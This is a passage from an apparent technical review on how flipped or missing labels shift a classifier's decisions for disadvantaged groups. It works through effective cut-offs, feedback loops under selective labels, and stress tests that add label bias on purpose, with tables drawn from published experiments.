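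A repair method can work poorly when it assumes the wrong kind of noise. Zhang and colleagues applied symmetric label bias to real datasets and then used confident learning, which removes examples whose labels look wrong. Confident learning assumes that errors depend on the class and ignores group membership. On Adult, a set of census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, the repaired classifier's error rate rose from 22.6% to 25.1% as the flip rate rose from 20% to 40%. The gap between the groups' true positive rates grew from 17 to 24 percentage points. On COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records from Florida used to predict reoffending, the error rate rose from 32.7% to 49.8%, but the gap stayed at about 20 points. On a set of credit records, neither figure got worse.

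### Equal noise and small groups

Class-symmetric noise can still hurt a small group more than a large one, because it moves scores towards 0.5, where they are harder to learn from a few examples. Suppose a simple classifier accepts people with a true probability of 0.6 if most of the training labels for people like them are positive. With 25 such people in the training data, it wrongly rejects everyone with this probability 15% of the time when the labels are correct and 27% of the time when e is 0.2. With 201 such people, the same noise raises the chance of wrong rejection from 0.2% to about 4%.

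Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, tested whether random label flipping affects groups differently, using four tabular datasets and one of online comments. They treated the original labels as correct, flipped a share of the training labels at random, and compared the retrained models with models trained on the original labels. In every dataset, the calibration error changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest. Flipping 5% of the labels was enough to change it significantly for the smallest groups. Models with very many adjustable weights were less sensitive to the flipped labels.

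Adebayo and colleagues suggest that once some labels are wrong, a model has too few clean examples of a small group to learn its patterns. They also suggest that a smaller proportion of the majority's labels may be wrong, but this is doubtful, because random flipping affects the same share of each group on average. The result is also limited as evidence of unfair decisions, because they compared each group's calibration error with its own starting value, so a group with a small initial error can show a large percentage change. They did not isolate group size from other differences between the groups.

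Errors in test labels had a similar effect. When the researchers flipped 10% of the test labels in an income-prediction task without changing the model, the measured calibration error changed by at least 20%. The change was again larger for the smallest group. A problem that an audit finds in a small group can therefore come partly from errors in the audit's own labels.

Training methods designed for noisy labels did not remove the difference. Adebayo and colleagues tested three on an image dataset in which the smaller group made up 30% of the data. Calibration for the larger group remained good until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but calibration for the smaller group was sensitive even to low error rates.

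### Experiments with known true labels

Nobody can check the effect of symmetric flipping on ordinary data, because the true labels are missing. Wick and colleagues got around this by creating the errors themselves. They used two kinds of data:

- Simulated people, whose features and true labels were both independent of group membership. The researchers varied the amount of label bias from 0 to 1.
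- COMPAS records, with the recorded two-year reoffending labels treated as the truth. The researchers varied the amount of label bias from 0 to 0.5. They removed some records so that both groups had the same share of positive true labels, and also ran the experiment on records without this adjustment.

They compared six systems. Two were ordinary logistic regressions, which compute a score from a weighted sum of the features. One was trained on the biased labels and the other on the true labels, an ideal that would be unavailable in practice. A third system made random predictions in proportion to the biased labels.

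The other three were logistic regressions that learned from biased labels but tried to equalise the groups' selection rates. One used reweighing, which gives examples different weights before training. Another added a training penalty equal to the squared difference between the groups' average scores. The last, which Wick and colleagues introduced, computed the same penalty on a separate set of unlabelled people.

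The researchers ran each experiment ten times, on ten newly simulated datasets or ten random splits of COMPAS, and reported averages. They measured fairness as the disadvantaged group's selection rate divided by the other group's, so 1 meant demographic parity. They measured accuracy with a weighted F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predictions for a class that are correct) and recall (the share of that class's members that the system finds). They calculated F1 once against the biased labels and once against the true ones.

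Fairness appeared to reduce accuracy only when accuracy was measured on the biased labels. On the true labels, the fairer classifiers' advantage over the ordinary one grew with the amount of label bias. When Wick and colleagues strengthened the fairness penalty in one test on COMPAS, with label bias fixed at 0.25, F1 fell on the biased labels and rose on the true ones. The differences were modest, with scores on each set of labels spanning only about 0.06.

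The five-band example has the same reversal. A fair rule that accepts the top three bands in both groups classifies 74% of people correctly at any flip rate. The table compares this rule with the classifier that best fits the biased labels, using both groups together.

| Flip rate ρ | Best fit to biased labels: agrees with labels | Best fit to biased labels: correct | Fair rule: agrees with labels | Fair rule: correct |
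|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 69.2% | 74.0% |
| 0.4 | 71.6% | 66.0% | 64.4% | 74.0% |
| 0.5 | 75.0% | 50.0% | 62.0% | 74.0% |

As the bias grows, the biased classifier matches more of the biased labels but gets more people wrong. Similarly, the accuracy of Wick and colleagues' ordinary classifier on the biased labels first fell and then recovered as they added bias. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) explains the recovery. Weak bias makes labels harder to predict, but under very strong bias a person's group almost determines the label, so a classifier that uses only the group scores well on those labels.

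The benefit of the fairness methods depended on true labels being independent of group. On the unadjusted COMPAS records, where true labels do depend on group, the methods reduced accuracy even against the true labels when label bias was low, and began to help only at higher levels. Wick and colleagues suggest this may be because label bias had become larger than the other biases in the data. An analyst who sees only biased labels cannot tell from the measured accuracy whether label bias is high enough for the methods to help.

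The COMPAS labels are not really the truth either. Wick and colleagues note that the records come from one county and cover reoffending only within two years, and that treating them as the truth means assuming that no crime goes undetected. They added their artificial errors to any already in the labels.

They also tested a combination of errors, keeping label bias at 0.2 while making positive examples from the disadvantaged group increasingly rare in the training data. The ordinary classifier became unfair to that group, while reweighing and the penalty on the training data overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. Only the penalty on unlabelled data kept the selection rates nearly equal, because that data came from the full population. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the study, called this reliance on fair unlabelled data a critical limitation. Another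 objected that Wick and colleagues used small datasets with few features and compared their systems with only one existing fairness method.

Favier and colleagues later ran a similar test with a different simulation and more existing methods. They kept the true labels independent of group but let the features depend on it, and also averaged ten runs. Under label bias, adversarial debiasing performed best on the true labels. This method trains a classifier so that a second model cannot predict a person's group from the classifier's output. Reweighing did not correct the label bias, so a method that aims for equal selection rates does not always recover the lost accuracy, even when the groups' true labels are equally distributed.

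## How flipped or missing positives move decisions for the disadvantaged group

Asymmetric bias affects only the records of B's qualified members and leaves A's labels correct. If the classifier can tell the groups apart, both one-sided flipping and missing positives move B's effective cut-off, while A's stays at one half because q(x) still equals p(x) for A.

### B's cut-off under each model

Under one-sided flipping, B's labels contain the same errors as under symmetric label bias, so the equation for B is the same:

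q_B(x) = (1 − ρ_B)p(x).

B's effective cut-off is therefore the same too:

p(x) > 1/(2(1 − ρ_B)).

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) point out in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* that this kind of flipping also describes one form of learning from "positive and unlabelled" data, in which some positives are labelled and everyone else counts as negative.

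Missing positives need a different calculation, because the number of people in the data changes. Among members of B with features x, a share p(x) is qualified, and βp(x) remains after the losses. The unqualified share, 1 − p(x), stays complete. The probability that a remaining person has a positive label is

q_B(x) = βp(x)/(βp(x) + 1 − p(x)).

This is above one half when βp(x) is larger than 1 − p(x), which gives

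p(x) > 1/(1 + β).

Sharma and Deshpande derived a single formula that covers both kinds of damage and also allows some of B's unqualified members to go missing. If β_neg is the keep rate for those unqualified members and c is β_neg divided by β, then

q_B(x) = (1 − ρ_B)p(x)/((1 − c)p(x) + c),

and, as long as ρ_B is below one half, B's effective cut-off is

c/(1 − 2ρ_B + c).

If no records are missing, c is 1 and the cut-off is the same as for one-sided flipping. If no labels are flipped and no negatives are missing, c is 1/β and the cut-off is the same as for missing positives.

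The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the keep rates, c. If B loses half its positives and half its negatives, c is still 1 and the cut-off does not move, although the classifier has less data to learn from. If B loses half its negatives and none of its positives, the cut-off falls to one third, which favours B. An analyst who finds that B's records are incomplete therefore needs to know whether positives or negatives are missing at a higher rate before predicting the direction of the error.

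Flipped and missing positives together raise B's cut-off more than either does alone. Suppose 80% of B's positives stay in the data and labellers then flip a quarter of those. B's cut-off becomes 0.714, so the classifier rejects members of B whose true probability is 0.7. It would have accepted them with only the flips, which give a cut-off of 0.667, or only the missing records, which give 0.556.

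In all these formulas, q_B(x) rises whenever p(x) rises, so the scores still rank the members of B correctly. Sharma and Deshpande proved this for their combined model, and Menon and colleagues proved it for a wider family of label errors. Because the AUC depends only on ranking, it can be good within B even when the cut-off is badly misplaced. In the example population, the true AUC within B is 0.806. A flip rate of 20% lowers the AUC measured on the observed labels to 0.748, because some of the supposed negatives are qualified people with high scores. Missing positives leave the measured AUC at 0.806 whatever the keep rate, because the positives that remain are a random sample of all B's positives.

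### When the two models do equal damage

Setting the two cut-offs equal gives

ρ_B = (1 − β)/2.

Under the one-half rule, a keep rate of 60% has the same effect as a flip rate of 20%. More positives have to be deleted than flipped because each flip also adds a negative. If 60 of 100 members of B with identical features are qualified, flipping ten positive labels produces a tie, with 50 positives and 50 negatives. Deleting ten positives leaves 50 against 40, and it takes 20 deletions to reach a tie.

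Flipped and missing positives leave different training data even when they lead to the same decisions. With ρ_B at 0.2, the example group B still has 1,000 records, of which 432 (43.2%) are positive. With β at 0.6, it has 784 records, of which 324 (41.3%) are positive. Without an outside count of applicants, an analyst can't tell that 216 records are missing and sees only two similar shares of positives.

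The match between flipping and missing positives also depends on the cut-off of one half. If an employer uses a cut-off t instead, flipping raises B's effective cut-off to t/(1 − ρ_B), while missing positives raise it to t/(t + β(1 − t)). These are equal when ρ_B = (1 − β)(1 − t), so the flip rate that matches a given keep rate falls as t rises.

| Chosen cut-off t | Effective cut-off, ρ_B = 0.2 | Effective cut-off, β = 0.6 | Flip rate that matches β = 0.6 |
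|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.417 | 0.455 | 0.267 |
| 1/2 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.200 |
| 2/3 | 0.833 | 0.769 | 0.133 |
| 0.8 | 1.000 | 0.870 | 0.080 |

Flipped labels do B more harm than missing positives when the employer is strict, and less when the employer is lenient. Flipping limits how high B's scores can go. When ρ_B is 0.2, even a person who is certain to be qualified scores only 0.8, so an employer who requires more than 0.8 accepts nobody from B. Missing positives impose no such limit, because if everyone with a given set of features is qualified, the records that remain are all positive and the score stays at 1.

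The difference can change many decisions. Suppose a firm gains 3 from each qualified person it accepts and loses 4 on each unqualified one, so t is 4/7, or 0.571. With correct labels, it accepts 600 members of the example group B. It accepts 400 when β is 0.6, and only 200 when ρ_B is 0.2. An engineer who found the two kinds of damage equal under the one-half rule and assumed the same for this firm would be wrong about 200 people.

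Missing positives have the same effect as giving less weight to the mistake of rejecting a qualified member of B. With β at 0.6, each such rejection counts as 0.6 of a mistake in training, on average. Engineers sometimes use this effect on purpose. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves how to change the share of negatives in a training set so that an ordinary learning method makes the best decisions when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. It also argues that such changes have little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian methods produce, so the size of the shift in practice may depend on the learning method as well as on β.

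Menon and colleagues proved that accepting people whose q(x) is above the observed share of positives leads to the same decisions as accepting people whose p(x) is above the true share, so neither kind of damage matters at this cut-off. If the firm applies this rule to B separately, its cut-off on the scores is 0.432 with the flipped labels and 0.413 with the missing ones, and both correspond to a true probability of 0.54. The rule minimises the average of the error rates among qualified and unqualified people, so it suits an employer only if that is the goal. In the example, it accepts the same 600 people as the one-half rule with correct labels, but only because no band has a true probability between 0.5 and 0.54.

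### The effect on the example population

The table shows what the classifier learns about each band of 200 members of B at the matched rates.

| True probability p(x) | Positive labels, ρ_B = 0.2 | Positive labels, β = 0.6 | Decision with correct labels | Decision with either kind of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 of 200 (8%) | 12 of 192 (6%) | Reject | Reject |
| 0.4 | 64 of 200 (32%) | 48 of 168 (29%) | Reject | Reject |
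| 0.6 | 96 of 200 (48%) | 72 of 152 (47%) | Accept | Reject |
| 0.7 | 112 of 200 (56%) | 84 of 144 (58%) | Accept | Accept |
| 0.9 | 144 of 200 (72%) | 108 of 128 (84%) | Accept | Accept |

B's effective cut-off is 0.625, so its results are the same as under symmetric label bias at 20%. The classifier accepts 400 members of B instead of 600, and B's true positive rate falls from 81.5% to 59.3%, while A's results don't change.

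The gap in true positive rates is therefore 22 points, versus 37 under symmetric label bias at the same flip rate. The extra 15 points come from unearned advantages for A. But symmetric bias at 20% also corrupts more labels, 200 instead of 108. If all 200 errors fell on qualified members of B, ρ_B would be 37%, B's cut-off would be 0.794, and the gap would be 48 points. So for the same number of wrong labels, one-sided flipping does more harm in this population.

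A can gain even though its cut-off is unchanged. When the number of places is fixed, a place that B loses goes to someone else. If the labels are correct, the employer who fills 800 places from a single ranking takes 400 people from each group. With ρ_B at 0.2 or β at 0.6, the employer takes 600 from A and 200 from B, the same split that symmetric bias at 20% produced. B loses 200 acceptances, as many as under the one-half rule, but here A gains them.

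All these figures are for a classifier that can tell the groups apart. If it cannot, it learns the same scores for both groups, and A's correct labels dilute B's errors. With equal numbers of A and B at every value of x and ρ_B at 0.2, a tenth of all positives have the wrong label, so the shared cut-off is 0.556 and no decision in the example changes.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports an experiment with models that detect disease in medical images. The researchers marked a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative in the training data. For each pairing of dataset and group attribute, they trained ten models on these labels and ten on the original ones, then tested them all on the original labels. Where the models could hardly tell the groups apart, the mislabelled group lost little accuracy, because the models applied to it what they had learned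 from the other group. The mislabelled group lost more accuracy the more easily the models could separate the groups, while the other group usually lost little or none. In one case, with sex as the attribute, the correctly labelled group also lost accuracy. The researchers believe this happened because the model had learned a separate rule for each group and so had less data for each rule.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* also found that flipping B's positives strongly affected B's true positive rate in every dataset. With only weak flipping, B did better when the researchers left it out of the training data. This makes sense if features predict qualification in much the same way for both groups, because a classifier trained on A's correct labels then works for B too. Blum and Stangl rule out training on A alone as a solution in their model by allowing the best classifier for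 B to differ from the best one for A.

A firm may have little reason to look for errors in B's labels. Liao and Naghizadeh proved that these errors reduce the firm's own payoff, but the loss comes only from its decisions about B. If B is a small share of applicants, the loss is small too, and the firm has less incentive to pay for better data.

### The collapse to total rejection

As more positives are flipped or missing, B's cut-off passes one band after another. Once it passes the best-qualified members of B, the classifier rejects the whole group. If p_max is the highest true probability in B, the collapse comes when

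ρ_B > 1 − 1/(2p_max), or β < (1 − p_max)/p_max.

In the example, p_max is 0.9.

| Flip rate ρ_B | Keep rate β | Accepted, B | True positive rate, B | Correct decisions, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.167 | Above 0.667 | 600 | 81.5% | 740 |
| 0.167 to 0.286 | 0.429 to 0.667 | 400 | 59.3% | 700 |
| 0.286 to 0.444 | 0.111 to 0.429 | 200 | 33.3% | 620 |
| Above 0.444 | Below 0.111 | 0 | 0% | 460 |

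The classifier can reject everyone in B even when some of B's labels are positive. When ρ_B is 0.45, 297 of B's 1,000 records still have positive labels, but these are a minority in every band. Rejecting everyone therefore agrees with 70.3% of B's labels, although it is right about only 46% of the people. If the employer sets a stricter cut-off, less label noise is enough to produce this result. At a cut-off of two thirds, the classifier rejects all of B when ρ_B passes 0.259 or β falls below 0.222.

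Blum and Stangl illustrate the collapse with a diagram in which a straight line divides the members of B into two equal halves. The best possible rule accepts everyone above the line and rejects everyone below it, but it errs on one third of people, because the features do not settle who is qualified. Each positive example then stays in the data with probability one third. For 180 members of B, the numbers are:

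- Above the line, there are 60 qualified and 30 unqualified people. Only 20 of the qualified remain in the data, so negatives outnumber positives by 30 to 20.
- Below the line, there are 30 qualified and 60 unqualified people. Only ten of the qualified remain, against 60 negatives.

Negatives are now the majority on both sides, so the rule that best fits the data rejects everyone. The formula gives the same result. A keep rate of one third puts the cut-off at 0.75, and nobody in the diagram has a true probability above two thirds.

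The change is abrupt in this model because everyone above the line has the same true probability. The classifier accepts all of them until the keep rate falls below one half, and then it accepts none. With flipping, the same switch happens at a flip rate of 25%. In a population with a wider range of probabilities, as in the five bands, acceptances fall gradually, and people who are almost certain to be qualified are the last to be rejected.

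If the features fully determine the true label, missing positives cause no collapse. Everyone above the line is qualified, so deleting some of them leaves only positive examples there, and q_B(x) is still 1. Blum and Stangl note that the classifier only needs enough data for some positives to remain. With a keep rate of 1%, about five of the example group's 540 qualified members would remain, which is usually too few to learn from, but ten thousand times as many applicants would be enough. Flipping, however, puts negative labels above the line. Once ρ_B passes one half, most labels there are negative, and the classifier rejects everyone in the group even though the features perfectly identify who is qualified.

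### Why later outcomes may not correct the error

Whether a firm discovers its mistake as it collects more data depends on whom it accepts, because many outcomes become visible only after a favourable decision. Researchers call these outcomes selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a judge sees every defendant's criminal history but learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases that person.

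Suppose the firm in the example started with labels flipped at a rate of 20%, and now records the true performance of everyone it hires. When a second, identical batch of applicants arrives, the firm rejects all 200 members of B in the 0.6 band, so it gets no new labels for them. Its only evidence about such applicants is still the old data, in which 48% of the labels are positive, so it will reject them in the next batch too.

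Errors in A's favour do not last in the same way. Under symmetric label bias at 20%, 104 of the 200 labels in A's 0.4 band are positive, so the firm accepts the next 200 applicants from that band. Only 80 of them are qualified. After this one batch, 46% of all 400 records are positive, and the firm stops accepting people from the band. B's disadvantage remains, which is why Liao and Naghizadeh describe flipped labels among B's qualified members as one of the hardest kinds of bias to correct.

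The outcome is worse if the firm records rejected applicants as unqualified instead of leaving them out. The 0.6 band in B then has 96 positive labels among 400 records, or 24%, and the percentage falls further with every batch. Many hospital datasets similarly record untested patients as healthy. Chang and colleagues describe the resulting loop, in which doctors test one group too little, the model trained on these labels underestimates the group's risk, and doctors who rely on the model order even fewer tests. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) notes that the same problem can arise outside medicine, wherever potentially biased decisions determine how people are labelled.

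The starting error in such a loop may be small. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared emergency visits by Black and white patients at two US teaching hospitals. They matched 235,830 visits on age, sex, main complaint and the urgency score that a nurse assigns on arrival. At the Boston hospital, doctors ordered blood cultures in 10.3% of white patients' visits and 9.5% of Black patients' visits, and complete blood counts in 63.0% and 61.3%. They ordered troponin, a test for heart damage, more often for Black patients (19.3% of visits) than for white patients (17.2%). The Michigan hospital had similar differences.

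If doctors had cultured every infected white patient, and the lower testing rate among Black patients applied equally to the infected and the uninfected, ρ_B for blood cultures would be about 8%. That would raise the cut-off for Black patients from 0.5 to 0.54. The study could not establish why doctors ordered the tests or which patients were ill, so the true ρ_B could be higher or lower. A shift of this size would affect few decisions in a single round, and most of the concern is about its effect over repeated rounds.

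Sharma and Deshpande modelled repetition by applying the same bias to the data repeatedly. With a flip rate of 20% in each round, 80% of B's positives keep their labels after one round, 64% after two and 51% after three. B's cut-off rises from 0.625 to 0.781 and then to 0.977, so the classifier accepts 400 members of B after the first round, 200 after the second and nobody after the third. When positives go missing instead, a keep rate of 60% does the same damage in the first round, but the classifier takes five rounds to reject everyone in B. The harm grows only if each round adds new errors. In the hiring example above, where the firm records the true performance of the people it hires, the harm to the 0.6 band persists but does not spread to the higher bands. Sharma and Deshpande acknowledge that their models are too simple to represent historical and social biases accurately.

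Rejected groups may also stop applying. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this a sampling feedback loop, in which low admission rates in one round discourage members of the same group from applying in the next, until the group may disappear from the candidate pool. In the combined formula, if qualified and unqualified people stop applying at the same rate, c stays at 1, so there is less data but the cut-off doesn't move because of it. If qualified people stop applying faster, perhaps because they have better options elsewhere, flipped labels in one round lead to missing positives in the next, which also move the cut-off.

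Checking only accepted people will not reveal the harm. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, proved that the gap in true positive rates measured this way is always zero, because every qualified person in the sample has been accepted, which makes the rate 100% for both groups. In the example, the true gap is 22 points. They also warn that a system trained to reduce measured gaps among accepted people can learn to hide the real ones. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on lending in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented both accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

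The same trap can arise without biased labels at the start. Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, modelled a series of unprejudiced firms that each hire one worker. The firms share data on past hires and use them to predict skill separately for each group, but they observe a worker's skill only after hiring. The groups are equally skilled, but by chance the early data may make the minority group look less skilled than it is. Firms then rarely hire its members, so they do not collect the data that would correct the estimate, which Komiyama and Noda call "perpetual underestimation".

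The average loss per hire, compared with always choosing the best candidate, shrinks towards zero as more firms hire if the groups are the same size, but the expected loss per hire persists if one group is smaller. Komiyama and Noda found that a temporary subsidy for hiring minority workers could prevent this persistent loss. The subsidy can end once firms have enough data on the minority, because the variety among applicants then leads firms to hire some minority workers without it, which keeps adding data.

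## Testing a dataset by adding label bias on purpose

The formulas for the effective cut-off assume unlimited data and a classifier that can tell the groups apart perfectly, but real classifiers have limited data and often can't identify a person's group with certainty. An injection test shows how much harm label bias would do with a particular dataset and training method. In this test, an analyst adds a known amount of bias to labels they trust, retrains the classifier and compares its decisions about each group.

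### The procedure

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, describe software that automates such tests. The steps are:

1. Choose a dataset with trustworthy labels, such as simulated data or records that experts have checked.
2. Split it into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings such as the cut-off, and a test set for the final scores. Keep all of one person's records in the same set.
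3. Choose a noise model and several error rates, including zero. The run at zero shows any gap that exists without the added bias.
4. Apply the noise model to the training and validation sets only. For one-sided flipping at 20%, for example, turn each of B's positive labels negative with probability 0.2.
5. Train the classifier and set its cut-off as in real use. Withhold the group column if the real classifier will not have it.
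6. Calculate each group's acceptance rate, true positive rate and false positive rate on the untouched test set.
7. Repeat with new random flips and splits, and report the average and the spread.

The validation labels need the same errors as the training labels because in practice both usually come from the same source.

### Common mistakes

The worst mistake is to corrupt the test labels too. Akpinar and colleagues give an example in which they removed members of one group from the data and then applied a repair method. The repair seemed to help more as the bias grew when they measured it on the biased data, but it brought no significant improvement on the original data.

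Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, call this the "biased ruler effect". In segmentation, a model learns to outline objects in pictures, and each label is an outline. The researchers shrank the outlines for some of the women in a set of 30,000 face images and left the men's unchanged. They scored the model by how much its outlines overlapped with the labels. When the share of women with shrunken outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between men's and women's scores fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points when measured against the corrupted labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the original labels.

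Another mistake is to treat the original labels as the truth. Akpinar and colleagues strongly recommend using only synthetic data unless the analyst thoroughly understands the biases in a real dataset. Suppose 10% of B's qualified members already have negative labels, and the analyst flips 20% of the remaining positives. The real flip rate is then 28%. If the classifier can tell the groups apart, B's cut-off moves from 0.556 to 0.694, while the analyst believes it moved from 0.5 to 0.625. B's true positive rate on the test set also leaves out the qualified people whose labels were already wrong.

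Skipping the run with no added bias can also hide existing bias. Isley and colleagues added points to men's admission scores and subtracted points from women's, then measured how much a model's prediction changed when they altered the gender cues in an application. With the original scores, the model favoured women by 0.64 points on a scale from 4 to 20, with a margin of error of 0.56. Their formula implies that each point added for men and subtracted for women shifts this figure by 1.82 points towards men. Adding and subtracting about 0.35 points would therefore have brought the measured bias to zero, and a test at that level alone would have detected no bias.

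Random flips can also spread errors too evenly. In the example, a 20% flip rate causes 108 errors in group B. If those errors all fall on people in the 0.6 and 0.7 bands, 41.5% of the qualified people there have the wrong label, and the classifier rejects both bands. It then accepts only 200 members of B, compared with 400 when the errors are spread evenly. An analyst who suspects that labellers make most of their mistakes on borderline cases should test that pattern too.

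### Flipped labels and missing people in eight comparisons

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports one of the broadest tests of this kind, covering five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images. It uses one of the tabular datasets, Adult, twice, grouping people once by gender and once by marital status, which makes eight comparisons.

The researchers flipped 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of B's positive labels in the training and validation sets. In a separate experiment, they instead removed 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of B's members at random. They trained each model ten times and scored it on test data without added bias. They did not give the models the group attribute, so the models could infer a person's group only from other features. To measure the strength of those features as proxies, the researchers trained a second classifier to predict group from them and calculated its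 AUC. An AUC of 0.5 means the features carry no information about group, and 1 means they separate the groups perfectly.

The table shows the average gap in true positive rates (A's rate minus B's) for logistic regression on tabular data and for neural networks on images.

| Dataset and attribute | Proxy strength | No flips | 20% flipped | 80% flipped | 100% flipped | No flips, all of B removed |
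|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, gender | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Crime rates of communities, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Adult, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| German credit records, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
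| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Folktables (US employment), race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

On the Adult dataset, split by gender, flipping a fifth of women's positive labels raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21, as much as deleting every woman from the training data did. When the researchers flipped all of women's positive labels, the true positive rate for women fell from 0.53 to 0.05, while men's hardly changed. Overall accuracy can hide this kind of harm. On the crime data, the gap rose from 0.33 to 0.67, but balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positives and on negatives, fell only from 0.84 to 0.81.

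The gap barely moved on Folktables and COMPAS, and none of the changes in those two rows was statistically significant. But on COMPAS, flipping all of B's positive labels sharply lowered the true positive rate in both groups, from 0.85 to 0.22 for white defendants and from 0.68 to 0.07 for Black defendants. A support vector classifier, another common type of model, predicted that nobody in either group would stay out of trouble, so its gap was zero and it satisfied equal opportunity perfectly. A report on an injection test should therefore give each group's true positive rate as well as the difference.

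Removing members of B had little effect in most cases. The gap grew significantly only on the chest X-rays and on Adult split by gender, where it did so only when no women remained. Removing all the unmarried people from Adult reduced the gap from 0.36 to 0.29.

The researchers removed people regardless of their label, so these results do not show that missing data is harmless. The experiment did not test missing positives, which raise B's cut-off.

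The researchers also compared leaving B out entirely with keeping B when 20% of its positive labels were wrong. The gap was smaller without B in six of the eight comparisons. The difference was larger than its standard deviation across runs only for Adult by marital status, so in the other cases a single run could easily give the opposite result. The researchers warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion. They advise saving scarce, high-quality data about disadvantaged groups for testing models, where it may be more useful than in training.

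### When a classifier cannot see the group

A classifier without proxies learns a single score for everyone with the same features. Suppose that A and B are equally large and have the same p(x), and that the features reveal nothing about group. Half of the training examples at every x then come from each group, so the probability of a positive label is the average of q_A(x) and q_B(x). Under symmetric label bias, this is

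q(x) = ½[ρ + (1 − ρ)p(x)] + ½(1 − ρ)p(x) = (1 − ρ)p(x) + ρ/2.

This is the formula for class-symmetric noise with an error rate of ρ/2, so the effective cut-off stays at one half. At that cut-off, A's undeserved positives exactly offset the positives that B loses. An analyst who adds symmetric label bias to data without proxies will therefore find little change in decisions, even though many labels are wrong.

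As with class-symmetric noise, the flips cancel out only at a cut-off of one half. The firm that requires a probability of two thirds would have an effective cut-off of 0.708 when ρ is 0.2, and would accept 200 people from each example group instead of 400. Unequal group sizes also spoil the balance. If B's share of the population is r, the effective cut-off under the one-half rule becomes

(½ − (1 − r)ρ)/(1 − ρ).

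With B at 20% of the population and ρ at 0.2, this is 0.425 for everyone, because A's undeserved positives outnumber B's lost ones.

One-sided flips have nothing to offset them. With equal groups,

q(x) = ½p(x) + ½(1 − ρ_B)p(x) = (1 − ρ_B/2)p(x),

and the classifier accepts a person only if

p(x) > 1/(2 − ρ_B).

The cut-off rises for both groups. In the example population, the classifier accepts 400 people from each group once ρ_B passes 0.333, 200 once it passes 0.571, and nobody once it passes 0.889. Each of these flip rates is twice the rate that causes the same loss in B when the classifier can tell the groups apart. But here A loses as many acceptances as B, and the gap in true positive rates is always zero.

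If B's share of the data is r and a fraction ρ_B of its positives are flipped, the shared cut-off is 1/(2(1 − rρ_B)). B's share helps to explain why Folktables and COMPAS behaved differently although both have weak proxies. Only 11% of the people in Folktables belong to B, so even flipping all of B's positives would raise a shared cut-off to just 0.562. The true positive rate there fell modestly, from 0.83 to 0.75 in A and from 0.79 to 0.66 in B. B's share is much larger in COMPAS, and at a share of 40% the same flips would raise the cut-off to 0.833.

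Most datasets lie between perfect proxies and none. If r(x) is B's share among people with features x, the cut-off for those people is

1/(2(1 − r(x)ρ_B)).

When ρ_B is 0.2, the cut-off is 0.61 if 90% of people with the same features belong to B, and 0.51 if 10% do. Members of A who resemble typical members of B therefore face the higher cut-off too, while members of B who resemble A mostly avoid the harm. This calculation assumes that people with the same features are equally likely to be qualified in both groups.

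### Measuring the role of proxies

The results on real data broadly fit this account. When all of B's positive labels were flipped, the gap rose by 0.47 on Adult by gender, where proxy strength was 0.93, and by 0.04 on Folktables, where it was 0.68. Adult by marital status is an exception. It has stronger proxies than Adult by gender, but its gap rose by only 0.27, partly because B's true positive rate started at just 0.29 and had less room to fall. The datasets also differ in many ways besides their proxies.

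A better comparison varies the proxies within one dataset. *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, a summary of the same experiments by Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, reports the effect of repeatedly removing the feature most closely correlated with group. On Adult by gender, cutting the number of features from 13 to 5 lowered the proxy strength from 0.93 to 0.56. On Folktables, cutting it from 15 to 7 lowered the strength from 0.68 to 0.55. In both datasets, label flips then widened the gap less, and the change was larger on Adult.

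Removing a feature can also remove information about who is qualified. As the derivation for one-sided flips shows, hiding group membership from the model can close the gap by lowering A's true positive rate, without correcting any labels. An analyst who removes proxies should check that B's true positive rate has risen, not just that A's has fallen.

Neural networks add a complication because label bias can change how strongly they encode a person's group. Parikh and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of men and women in their test with face images. As the share of women with shrunken outlines rose from 0% to 100%, the distance between the two groups' average representations grew from 7.5 to 19.0. The images had not changed, but a model that distinguishes men from women can fit the biased outlines more closely.

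### Group size and the cut-off in mammograms

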